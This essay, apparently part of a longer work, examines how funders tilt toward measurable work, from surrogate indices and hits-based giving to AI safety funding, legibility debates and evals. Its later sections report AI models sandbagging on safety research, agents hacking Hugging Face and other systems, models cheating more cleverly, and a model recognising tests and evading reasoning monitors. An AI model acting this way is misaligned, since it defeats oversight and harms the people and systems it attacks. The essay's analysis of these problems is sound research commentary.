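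Suppose a trial finds that smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2. Older records show that each extra point in maths goes with a 0.6 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance. The predicted effect of smaller classes on finishing school is 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.5, or 4 percentage points. The weights come from the older records, so the researchers don't have to decide how much each test matters.

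The prediction requires three assumptions:

1. The trial compares like with like, which random assignment ensures.
2. The programme affects the late outcome only through the early measures, and nothing hidden drives both the early measures and the late outcome. This is the surrogacy assumption.
3. People with the same early results and backgrounds do equally well later in both sets of data. This is the comparability assumption.

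Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. If smaller classes also teach children patience or confidence, and these raise earnings without affecting test scores, the index will miss that part of the benefit. Using more early measures helps because each may capture a path that the others miss.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on nine years of quarterly records from a late-1980s randomized trial of a Californian job programme for people on welfare. In Riverside County, where 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 in the comparison group, the programme raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set this result aside and tried to predict it from Riverside's early results and the records of 13,725 people in three other counties.

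| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far (points) | Index's prediction for nine years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index's estimate was within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The effect faded, so a funder who assumed it would last at its level so far would have expected nearly twice the real benefit. For earnings, the index predicted a gain of $239 a quarter, close to the actual $249, while the average gain over the first six quarters was $327.

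The test was somewhat easier than it looks because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters. But those quarters account for only about 2 of the 6.4 points. For the other thirty quarters, the prediction implies an average effect of about 5.0 points, and the actual effect was 5.3.

With the full records, the researchers could also check the assumptions. Surrogacy held up reasonably well, since being in the programme made no significant further difference to employment once they accounted for six quarters of early results. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside had different later employment from people elsewhere with similar early results and backgrounds. If that gap was the same for everyone in Riverside, it would cancel out in a comparison of people inside and outside the programme, which may explain why the prediction was still good.

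A funder using the method to predict late results can't run these checks, because they require those results. If she drops an assumption, she learns very little. Without surrogacy, the Riverside data allow any effect on employment from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4.

Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that researchers have checked against long-run results. One entry would be their own study of a job training programme widely praised as the most successful of its kind in its state. An index that works for job training may not work for clinics. It may also stop working once funders pay for improvements in it, since schools that get money for test scores can teach to the test.

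The method also needs data on people who have already reached the late outcome. Nine years of records can help predict nine-year effects, but no one has records linking bed nets to population size a century later. GiveWell's estimate of malaria's effect on income has a similar limit. It applies a relationship from past eradication campaigns to Nigeria today. GiveWell adjusts for differences between the settings, but nobody can check the result yet because the young children who receive the medicine now will not be earning for years.

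### Paying for likely failures

Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who wanted to shrink extravagant estimates, later helped to run Open Philanthropy on different principles. In a 2016 essay for the organization, he called its approach "hits-based giving". He compares a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder who cares only about the expected result should be indifferent between them. He suspects that much of the best philanthropy resembles the second grant, with a few huge successes making up for many failures.

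Karnofsky's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution in crop yields, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. He also cites the conservative legal movement in the United States, drawing on a history by Steven Teles, the political scientist who doubts that formal methods suit advocacy. He chose these cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good.

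He concludes that a funder looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence beforehand. Strong evidence usually exists only where someone has already paid for it, so requiring it would lead the funder to ideas that others have explored. He adds that staff who have to defend a grant in public may avoid one whose case is complex or hard to summarize. Open Philanthropy therefore tried to have some staff recommend grants internally and others write the public explanation after decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

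A serious weakness of this approach is that nobody has counted the similar grants that failed, so his examples show that hits occur but not how often. If the second grant's chance of success were 1% instead of 10%, it would prevent 50 deaths on average, a tenth as many as the safe grant. Few people could tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance before making the grant.

Suppose a funder makes twenty such grants and none succeeds. This would happen 12% of the time if each grant had a 10% chance of success, and 82% of the time if each had a 1% chance. If she initially thought these two chances equally likely, she should now be about 87% confident that the chance was only 1%. So she can learn from failures, but only if she counts them and knows when a grant has failed. If successes take twenty years to appear, a portfolio that will never produce one looks the same as a good one for most of that time.

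The approach also depends on whose judgement the funder trusts. Karnofsky wants grants to rest on the judgement of people who know a field extremely well, and he accepts that staff will often be friends with the people they fund. He proposes disclosing these connections and looking for the best counterarguments, but opposes a strict ban on such connections because it could rule out some of the best ideas. Few outsiders will be able to notice if the staff are wrong.

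Hits-based giving is compatible with his earlier argument for shrinkage if a field's best projects are far better than its typical ones and the advisers can partly identify them. If the advisers can't, judging projects by their best plausible outcome, as the essay suggests doing for importance, will favour those with the wildest estimates.

### Dividing the budget

A funder can limit this risk by reserving only part of her money for long shots. She divides the budget between kinds of work and ranks projects only within each part. This can help in the earlier example, where vaccination drives have an assessable share of 0.9 and research programmes have a share of 0.2, but the funder does not know either figure.

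| Project | Value of assessable effects | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Drive A | 9 | 10 |
| Drive B | 7.2 | 8 |
| Research programme A | 6 | 30 |
| Research programme B | 4 | 20 |

If she has money for two projects and ranks all four on one list, she funds both drives, worth 18 in total. If she reserves one grant for each kind of work, she funds drive A and research programme A, worth 40. Projects of the same kind have the same share here, so the ranking within each kind is right.

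Dividing the budget achieves less when the low scores were accurate. If research also had a share of 0.9, programme A would be worth only about 6.7, and the divided budget would achieve 16.7 instead of 18. If the research did harm worth 20 that the funder had not counted, the divided budget would achieve −4.

The method also leaves her with the hard question of how large each part should be. A funder with one set of odds would not need to divide her money for its own sake, and would put it all into the better kind of work until its returns fell. The maximality rule permits, but does not require, a funder who cannot settle on a single set of odds to divide her money. Under bracketing, she would set aside the effects she is clueless about and fund the drives.

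Each part of the budget also protects its projects from comparison with those in the other parts. If the best available research programme is poor, it still gets the research grant, and staff who depend on that money have little reason to point this out. The funder can reduce this problem by letting each part save its money until a project meets a minimum standard. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, discusses where to set the bar for a grant after investigating it. A funder with separate budgets has to set that bar for each one.

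### Longer grants for scientists

In 1980, Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two that built on his earlier work and urged him to drop the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into the third. He later said that the NIH would have ended his funding if he had not produced strong data in time. In 2007, he shared a Nobel Prize for that work.

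In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) asked whether a different kind of grant would make such choices more common. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a defined project, and is hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organization, funds people instead of projects, usually for an initial five years. Its scientists can change direction without asking permission, the first review is lenient, and those who lose their place get two more years of support while they look for other funding.

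The researchers compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields. The prizes were small, so the winners still needed NIH grants.

Before the appointments, the institute's scientists had published an average of 8.5 papers that ranked among the most-cited 1% for their year, against 3.7 for the prize winners. So the researchers estimated each person's chance of appointment from earlier papers, funding, field, sex and other characteristics. They dropped 49 people who had no good match, gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the appointees, and compared how output changed in each group after the appointments.

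By this measure, appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, the number in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number in the most-cited 1% by 97%. The institute's scientists also published roughly a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before appointment, although that estimate compares different people, not the same people over time. The subjects of their papers changed more, too. One would expect this pattern if they took more risks.

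The two groups' output stayed close for about three years after appointment, then diverged in the fourth or fifth year. A funder who reviewed these scientists after three years would have seen no benefit from the longer grants.

Selection remains the main difficulty, because the weighting can only adjust for characteristics that the researchers recorded. An expert panel chose the institute's scientists after reading their plans, and it may have recognized people who were about to try something new anyway. Azoulay and colleagues reply that similar panels chose the prize winners, that both groups' earlier papers were about equally novel, and that universities nominated the institute's candidates, who could not apply on their own. They concede that they cannot rule out that the panel was good at spotting future pioneers. The increase in failures makes it less likely that the panel simply chose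 better scientists, but a panel that picked risk-takers would also produce more failures.

Another difficulty is that the institute's scientists had large research budgets and did not publish more papers per dollar than those who relied on the NIH. The researchers answer that papers per dollar is a poor measure of what a scientist achieves if original ideas are scarce. The institute also combined long grants with more money, more freedom and better feedback, so the study cannot show which of these mattered.

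It does suggest that a funder can tolerate early failure without tolerating it indefinitely. About 15% of the institute's scientists lost their appointments at the first review, and 28% of the rest lost theirs at the second. Recent publications made no clear difference to the first decision but strongly affected the second, with highly cited papers counting about twice as much as papers in general.

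That kind of review takes a lot of eminent scientists' time, and the institute applied it to people who were already exceptional. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the NIH could easily copy it at scale. They also note that Congress makes grants to projects easier to defend than grants to people, and that a public agency must spread its money across many institutions. Natsios described a similar constraint on American foreign aid.

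### Which distortions each correction reaches

These corrections address different causes of the tilt toward near-term, measurable work, and using the wrong one can make things worse.

| Distortion | Correction that can help | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators can assess more of the value of some kinds of work than of others | Adjustments for omitted effects, or separate budgets | A view on whether omitted effects are good or bad on average |
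| Important results arrive after the decision | Surrogate index | Older records of people who have reached the late outcome |
| Reviewers drop people before slow work pays off | Longer grants with a later, stricter review | Judges who can recognize good work |
| The highest estimate is often the noisiest | Sceptical cuts to uncertain figures | A sensible starting expectation |
| Staff avoid grants that are hard to defend on paper | Separating the decision from the public explanation | Trust in the staff |
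| Studied subjects attract the money that pays for more study | A reserve for subjects with little evidence | Some way to tell when a long shot has failed |

Reducing estimates out of scepticism suits an evaluator who tends to believe bold claims. If she instead ignores research, reducing its estimate further will increase the bias. A surrogate index, which predicts late outcomes from early ones, addresses delay. But it favours programmes whose early outcomes someone has already linked to late ones, so it may shift even more money toward well-studied fields.

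None of these corrections fixes false figures. If a health district inflates its vaccination count, a surrogate index based on that count will overstate the long-run benefit. The corrections also can't address questions nobody has asked, because an adjustment requires someone to have thought of the effect, and a reserve for long shots requires someone to propose a project. Those questions call for something like Ben St's epistemic audit, which examines why the evidence is missing before anyone sets the effect aside.

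These corrections also fail where nobody can say whether an omitted effect is good or bad. GiveWell could not adjust for the effect of bed nets on future population without first deciding whether to raise or lower its estimate, and contribution analysis cannot settle that. A donor could split her money between nets and projects to reduce extinction risk, but she still would not know whether either does more good than harm in the long run.

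## The claim that AI safety research favours tractable problems

Some donors try to reduce the risk of extinction by funding AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of this research concerns alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend, including systems that may one day be more capable than the people overseeing them. Some researchers in the field say it has drifted toward easy problems. If they are right, even people who chose the field because of a danger they cannot yet observe tend to prefer tractable work.

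John Wentworth argues that most researchers work on problems where they can make progress rather than on the problems that matter. Wei Dai argues that solving a problem that company leaders already understand may do harm, because it removes their reason to wait.

### Wentworth's account of the drift

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares the large majority of AI safety researchers and activists to the drunk man who looks for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there. He does not argue for this claim but links to earlier essays that do, and says that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. He instead offers an explanation of why the field has drifted toward tractable problems, which could be sound even if he exaggerates how far the field has drifted.

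He thinks the main cause is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice tries to work out how to make an AI reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. She comes to understand why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see these results, though it is hard for anyone to measure how much his work improves humanity's chances of survival.

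Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and after a year 10% of the first group and 80% of the second have results. If everyone else leaves, 45 people remain and only 5 of them (11%) work on hard problems, although nobody preferred the easy ones. Wentworth concedes that this process would look the same if the easy problems were the right ones. Funders who select this way treat results as a surrogate outcome for safety, without records linking the two.

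He thinks something similar happens inside AI companies. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI first and hears two theories of how hard alignment is will probably adopt the one that is easier to reconcile with racing.

Wentworth's other cause is that researchers "flinch away" from hard problems. In his example, a researcher named Carol notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide its failures and spoil the feedback used to train it. She briefly wonders how to manage without reliable feedback, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. She may later say that work on the easier version is useful progress, or that near-term AIs will solve the rest. Wentworth says that if someone argues her out of one justification, she will find another.

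The flinching explanation is much harder to test than the selection explanation. Funding records could show whether researchers with visible results are more likely to have their grants renewed. But if any reason for choosing a tractable problem can count as a rationalization, nothing researchers say about their choices could show that Wentworth is wrong about them.

He blames recruitment through effective altruism clubs at universities. He thinks the hard problems require roughly the ability and training of a physics postdoc, and he wants such people to form a mostly separate community. One later reviewer of the post replied that he is wrong about the technical background of people at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and that much of what he calls streetlighting is correct prioritization by tractability. Another reviewer found his account of flinching insightful but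 thought researchers with good taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the problem.

The field is already separate from academia in some ways. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how young researchers can train, find funding and publish their work without leaving the AI safety community. Many of them expect human-level AI soon and think writing academic papers takes too long. This probably gives the community's own funders more influence over who stays.

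### The comparison with neural networks

In a comment on Wentworth's post, the researcher Leo Gao compared Wentworth's view to that of older specialists in language and computer vision who dismissed neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems. They said the networks only matched surface patterns, so making them bigger was no progress toward understanding. Early networks did often fail at basic reasoning, but networks later improved enormously, and more direct approaches to understanding did no better. Gao concludes that progress on a hard problem may not look like an attack on it. He adds that at least 90% of the papers at a leading AI conference are useless for building general AI, yet AI has advanced alarmingly fast.

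Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but he complained that in alignment the poor work is also what spreads. Gao answered that the same was true of AI in general. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and a paper showing how performance improves with scale went almost unnoticed at first.

The comparison shows that critics of tractable work can be badly wrong, but Gao chose a case where the tractable work succeeded, much as Pritchett chose a think tank in a country that later boomed. Researchers working on language could also see their systems improve, whereas alignment researchers cannot yet observe whether their methods work on systems more capable than people.

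Wentworth proposed asking whether a piece of work will still be useful once someone has solved the rest of the problem. Both men thought that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, might pass this test. Wentworth said it could plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. Their dispute is therefore partly about whether tractable steps will lead to the hard problem soon enough.

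Another defence of tractable work is that it influences policy. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organize ILIAD, a conference that Wentworth praises for its focus on hard problems. He argued that experiments in which current AIs misbehave in frightening ways probably affect policy far more than long conceptual essays. Wentworth agreed that such demonstrations may help AI safety politically, but thinks they do almost nothing to align an AI much smarter than people. An evaluator who judged these demonstrations only by how much they contribute to a technical solution would leave out what may be their main benefit.

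### Wei Dai's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's decision to work on alignment at the AI company Anthropic prompted Wei Dai to write *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field, so he was puzzled that the news made him feel bad. He concluded that he wanted them to work on different problems.

He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, while the problem seems unsolved. He calls it illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so that they may well go ahead regardless. He grants that this is a matter of degree. The argument runs as follows:

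1. Leaders hold back an AI system while a legible problem seems unsolved.
2. Solving that problem therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Some illegible problems could also cause a catastrophe, and leaders won't wait for anyone to solve them.
4. Earlier deployment leaves researchers less time to solve the illegible problems.
5. So work on highly legible problems has a low or even negative expected value.

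Dai concludes that the most important work is to make illegible problems legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith distinguishes people's ability to develop AI safely from their ability to hold AI development back when necessary. In these terms, Dai claims that progress in the first can weaken the second. If he is right, an evaluator who counts only the solved problem leaves out a harm, as she would if she ignored that a foreign clinic weakened pressure on the local government.

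Dai's examples of problems that are legible to most AI companies include a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons or says that it wants humans to go extinct. He was reluctant to give examples of illegible problems because most readers would dismiss them or fail to understand them. In a follow-up post, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (Dai, 2025), he listed the problems he has tried to explain over the years. Many are philosophical, such as whether AIs will be any good at philosophy.

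### Legible to leaders or scored by a benchmark

Whether leaders can understand a problem is separate from whether it has a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks used to compare AI systems. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes "number-go-up" tasks, whose results anyone can check as a number, such as making a model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick it into breaking its rules). It is harder to put a number on whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, but a leader can understand that question. Many leaders have probably never heard of some of the tasks that researchers can score. The placements below are illustrative.

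| | Researchers can score it | Researchers cannot easily score it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders understand it | Does the model refuse to help build a biological weapon? | Will today's safeguards work on a smarter model? |
| Most leaders do not | Can researchers find a flaw that colleagues hid in a model? | Does the model reason well about philosophy? |

Wentworth's complaint is mostly about work in the left-hand column, and Dai's is about work in the top row, so they disagree about some projects. For example, an experiment that makes an obscure danger visible to politicians may be easy and measurable. Wentworth would say that it doesn't bring anyone closer to aligning a superhuman AI, but by Dai's argument it may be among the most valuable things a researcher can do.

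frmsaul wants more benchmarks for safety research, partly because companies would compete on them. AI systems could then do the measurable work and free people for the rest. A benchmark could also show whether a model deliberately underperforms on safety research, which frmsaul says OpenAI caught its GPT-6 Astra model doing. Even so, people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

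### Would leaders wait?

Readers of Dai's post mostly disputed his first premise, which one commenter called "the halt assumption". That commenter pointed out that alignment was plainly unsolved in 2025 and leaders were not stopping. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Others expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if researchers had shown a 20% chance of catastrophe.

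We can calculate the effect of this premise in a simple case. Suppose that an illegible problem will certainly cause a catastrophe if it is unsolved at deployment, and that researchers have a 5% chance of solving it in each year before then. A legible problem has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if unsolved. With extra work, researchers would solve the legible problem by year 8, and companies would deploy then. Without that work, researchers would solve it in year 10. Leaders would then deploy in year 10 if they waited for the solution, or in year 8 with the problem unsolved if they didn't.

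| | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if leaders would wait | Chance if they would not |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra work | 40% | 27% |
| With the extra work | 34% | 34% |

The extra work does good overall if the chance that leaders would wait is below about 51%. This threshold depends on how dangerous the illegible problem is. If the problem had only a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when unsolved, the extra work would do good overall unless leaders were more than 97% likely to wait.

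One reader of the follow-up post doubted that such problems are very dangerous. The reader argued that the more years people discuss a problem without anyone explaining how it would lead to catastrophe, the less likely it is to cause one. Others thought that many philosophical questions could wait until people had built a powerful AI that they could still correct.

Dai answered doubts about the first premise by narrowing his claim to problems "actually likely to gate deployment". This saves the argument but makes it apply to fewer projects. One commenter thought that no company would delay a model because the document describing how it should behave was mediocre. If so, Carlsmith's work on such a document would make AI safer without making it arrive sooner. Work on a legible problem can also strengthen the case for caution, for example if researchers keep finding that attacks on a model's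 safeguards succeed and defences fail.

Some commenters thought that the premise fails because a company leader who wants to slow down can be replaced by investors or overtaken by rivals, so explaining the problem to him better may change little. Dai replied that governments and international agreements would have to override the market. Herd and cousin_it wrote in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* that by November 2026 substantial money and effort were going into slowing AI down as well as into alignment.

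Wentworth worried less about lost time than about progress on legible problems, which he thought often made the illegible ones worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method, has since described this kind of danger in his 2026 lectures, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He says that current training methods produce models that seek high scores, and that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Fixing the visible cheating may therefore leave some undetected.

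Dai also summarizes Christiano's defence of such work as he understands it, which is that researchers may need to align current models first to gain the knowledge and skills for aligning much more capable ones. On this view, work on legible problems can help researchers solve illegible ones.

### Learning from visible failures

Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* quotes the economics blogger Nicholas Decker comparing alignment to aviation safety. In his account, engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. They find metal fatigue in an engine, require inspections and move on to the next fault, and they also test for faults before anything crashes. Decker expects researchers to make AI safe in the same way, and doubts that they will find anything deep without working on the systems themselves. If he is right, researchers can usefully study only tractable problems.

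One commenter on Dai's post applied similar reasoning to timing, arguing that the most valuable safety work may come just before AIs become dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate the problems and test solutions. The problems will also be most legible then, so legibility would be a sign that it is time to work on them. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, makes the related argument that if nobody can arrange a global pause, safety-minded companies should use up their lead over rivals at the last moment, on alignment research with very advanced AIs. But his example leads are two and six months, which may be too short for a problem that needs years of groundwork.

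Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objects to the aviation comparison. He imagines that Decker falls into Hell, where slow-witted demons make him do clerical work and beat him for mistakes and escape attempts, which soon stop. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him and give them superhuman strength. They have corrected every fault they noticed, but they have learned little about what he would do once he could overpower them. This differs from aviation because an aeroplane's engine does not behave better when an inspector is watching.

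The disagreement is about whether future failures will resemble the ones researchers can study now. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. If those worries are justified, good results on today's models are weak evidence about the most important problem, which is aligning future models.

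### What leaders learned from the 2026 incidents

In 2026, leaders saw an unplanned demonstration of what AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, can do. Agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's agents also broke into outside systems. In The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu notes that Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI work then joined calls to slow development. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, and Lieu described it as a response to the problem of a model that has "gone rogue".

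These reactions support the view that some problems become legible without much help as AI improves. They also partly support Dai's first premise, since several leaders said publicly that they wanted to go more slowly. But in a statement that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted on his website, leading figures at AI companies say that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A leader may therefore recognize a problem and deploy anyway.

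Commentators disagree about which problem the incidents revealed. Christiano says that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that better-trained and better-monitored models would escape human control, and blames companies for training models to maximize narrow measures such as user approval and benchmark scores. In *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, Richard Hanania (2026) compares the tests to crashing cars without seat belts or airbags and concluding that cars are inherently unsafe.

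Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes this as a belief in operational excellence and moderate caution. Leaders who share this belief will probably see the incidents as failures of security and monitoring, and may consider the problem solved once agents stop breaking out. Questions about what the agents were trying to do, and how far training had taught them to hide it, would then remain as illegible as before.

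Dai's argument would then count against some of the most popular responses to the incidents. He warned that work on a problem can become harmful once leaders understand that problem, if they still don't understand other serious ones. If companies really are holding back until they can contain their agents, containment research is the kind of work he warned about. He suggested persuading leaders instead that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers understand. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the Hugging Face attack may be the jolt that society needs, but adds that society is "still mostly not waking up".

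## What AI safety grants and publications show

Neither Wentworth nor Dai measures what AI safety researchers work on, but grant databases and lists of publications allow a rough check.

A critic needs evidence on three points to show that a preference for assessable results has skewed the field. Work that produces a score must take up a growing share of the money or effort. That share must be too high, meaning that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. And the share must have grown because scored work is easy to judge, not because such work became cheaper or more useful.

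### What funders pay for

The best evidence of a rising share comes from the grants of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. As of late October 2024, its public database listed about $28 million in grants that year for technical AI safety research. By an outside count based mostly on grant titles, 68% of this money went to benchmarks and other evaluations ("evals"), which test what an AI system can do or tends to do. Funding for all other technical safety research had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

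These figures imply that evals received about $19 million in 2024, while other work received about $9 million, down from about $45 million in 2022. If funding for other work had stayed at $45 million, evals would have received 30% of the total instead of 68%. So evals' share is high partly because the funder cut back on other work.

A member of the funder's staff pointed out that the database did not yet include every grant approved in 2024, so the count was a modest underestimate and not directly comparable with earlier years. The count also left out much of the money for training new researchers, which came from a separate programme.

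Later funding is larger, but there is less information about how it is divided. In its 2025 *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, more than the database had listed for nearly all of 2024. It offered grants ranging from credits for using companies' AI models to seed money for new organizations.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs another large fund, the Alignment Project. It launched in 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. UK AISI says the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Some of this came from AI companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

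UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two goals for the fund: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. Work toward either goal may or may not produce a score. A team that builds a monitor to catch sabotage can report how often the monitor works, while a team that tries to prove that a system would never attempt sabotage has nothing to measure until it finishes.

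Nobody appears to have classified AI safety grants by how measurable their results are. The share that goes to evals is a poor substitute because it could overstate or understate the share that goes to measurable work. A benchmark is a measuring tool, but whether it leads anyone to build safer AI may be as hard to measure as the value of a theorem. Much work outside evals, such as training a model to resist jailbreaks, also has measurable results. Grant databases also omit the proposals that funders rejected and those that researchers never wrote because they expected rejection, which is where a preference for measurable work would be easiest to see.

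### What researchers publish

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a project of Arb Research, sorts about 800 papers and posts by research agenda. The table totals the review's lists, excluding its separate lists of companies' outputs.

| Type of work | Outputs listed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling models' behaviour, mostly from the outside | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
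| Evals | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Aligning AI with groups of people or other AIs | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to help align AI | 25 | 3% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

Evals outnumber theory by nearly three to one. But 57 of the 183 evals are "redteams", in which researchers attack a model to see what it does, and these may produce a striking example instead of a score.

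The review can't show whether evals make up a growing share of the field. It contains about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, and the reviewers attribute part of the increase to looking harder. In 2025 they gave evals a top-level section because there were so many, but the number of evals can grow without their share growing.

The reviewers also acknowledge that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper on, so a theorist who spends two years confused about a hard problem adds nothing to the count. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a reader from AE Studio, a company whose work they listed, said three titles in its section did not match any real publication.

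Publication counts also miss most of the work inside companies. The review estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work "in some sense" on adjusting models by optimizing their output, but it lists only 18 papers and posts on this. Another estimate puts the whole technical field at about 600 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. The two estimates must define the field differently. If company teams that adjust models count as safety researchers, the field is probably much more focused on scores than its publications suggest.

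### Other reasons for the growth of evals

Cheaper access to AI models could explain much of the growth. Anyone with an account and some credits can test how a company's model behaves, but usually only employees can change how the company trains its models. Cheap access should encourage all kinds of experiments on models, whether or not they produce a score. The large number of interpretability papers fits this explanation, since much interpretability work has no agreed measure of success.

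The supply of researchers may matter too. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, MATS trains more than 100 aspiring safety researchers a year, and graduates of such programmes have contributed to interpretability, evals and research on losing control of AI. A newcomer with a few months can finish an experiment more easily than a theory, so evals could grow with the number of newcomers even if funders had no preference for measurable work. This explanation is hard to separate from Wentworth's, because newcomers may choose experiments to win the next grant.

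A third possibility is that funders deliberately paid for measurement because there was too little of it. Open Philanthropy had invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks, and its staff member said that many of the 2024 grants came from that call. The staff member argued that people learn from evals what a model can do and how quickly models are improving, which can make them more willing to pay for safeguards. If that was the motive, the funder was trying to make more things measurable rather than choosing work because its effects were already easy to measure.

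The finished benchmarks do not show that the grants were worth their cost. At least two of the grants went to professors who were developing AI agents themselves, so some of the money may have made agents more capable. A funder who counted only the benchmarks would leave out that possible harm.

Better records could help separate these explanations. If cheap access was the main cause, evals should have grown gradually as models became cheaper to use, whereas if the call for proposals was the main cause, they should have jumped after it. Renewal records could help test for the selection Wentworth describes, but only if funders released rejections as well as grants.

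### Whether scores track safety

Whether the share of evals is too high depends partly on whether they measure safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. More capable models scored higher on many of the benchmarks, so a company could present general capability gains as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues proposed limiting safety research to goals that are clearly separable from general improvements in AI.

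A newer concern is that capable models may score well because they recognize tests. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests. Zvi expects evals to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

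Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half the tests, evaluators will see a 5% rate. If its successor recognizes 90% of them, they will see 1%, and the successor will look five times safer even though it behaves no better in use. Signs that a model recognizes tests therefore make a good score harder to interpret, though they do not prove that the score is misleading, because the model may behave the same way whether or not it recognizes a test.

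Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that nobody can safely put a very advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers therefore have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the advanced system.

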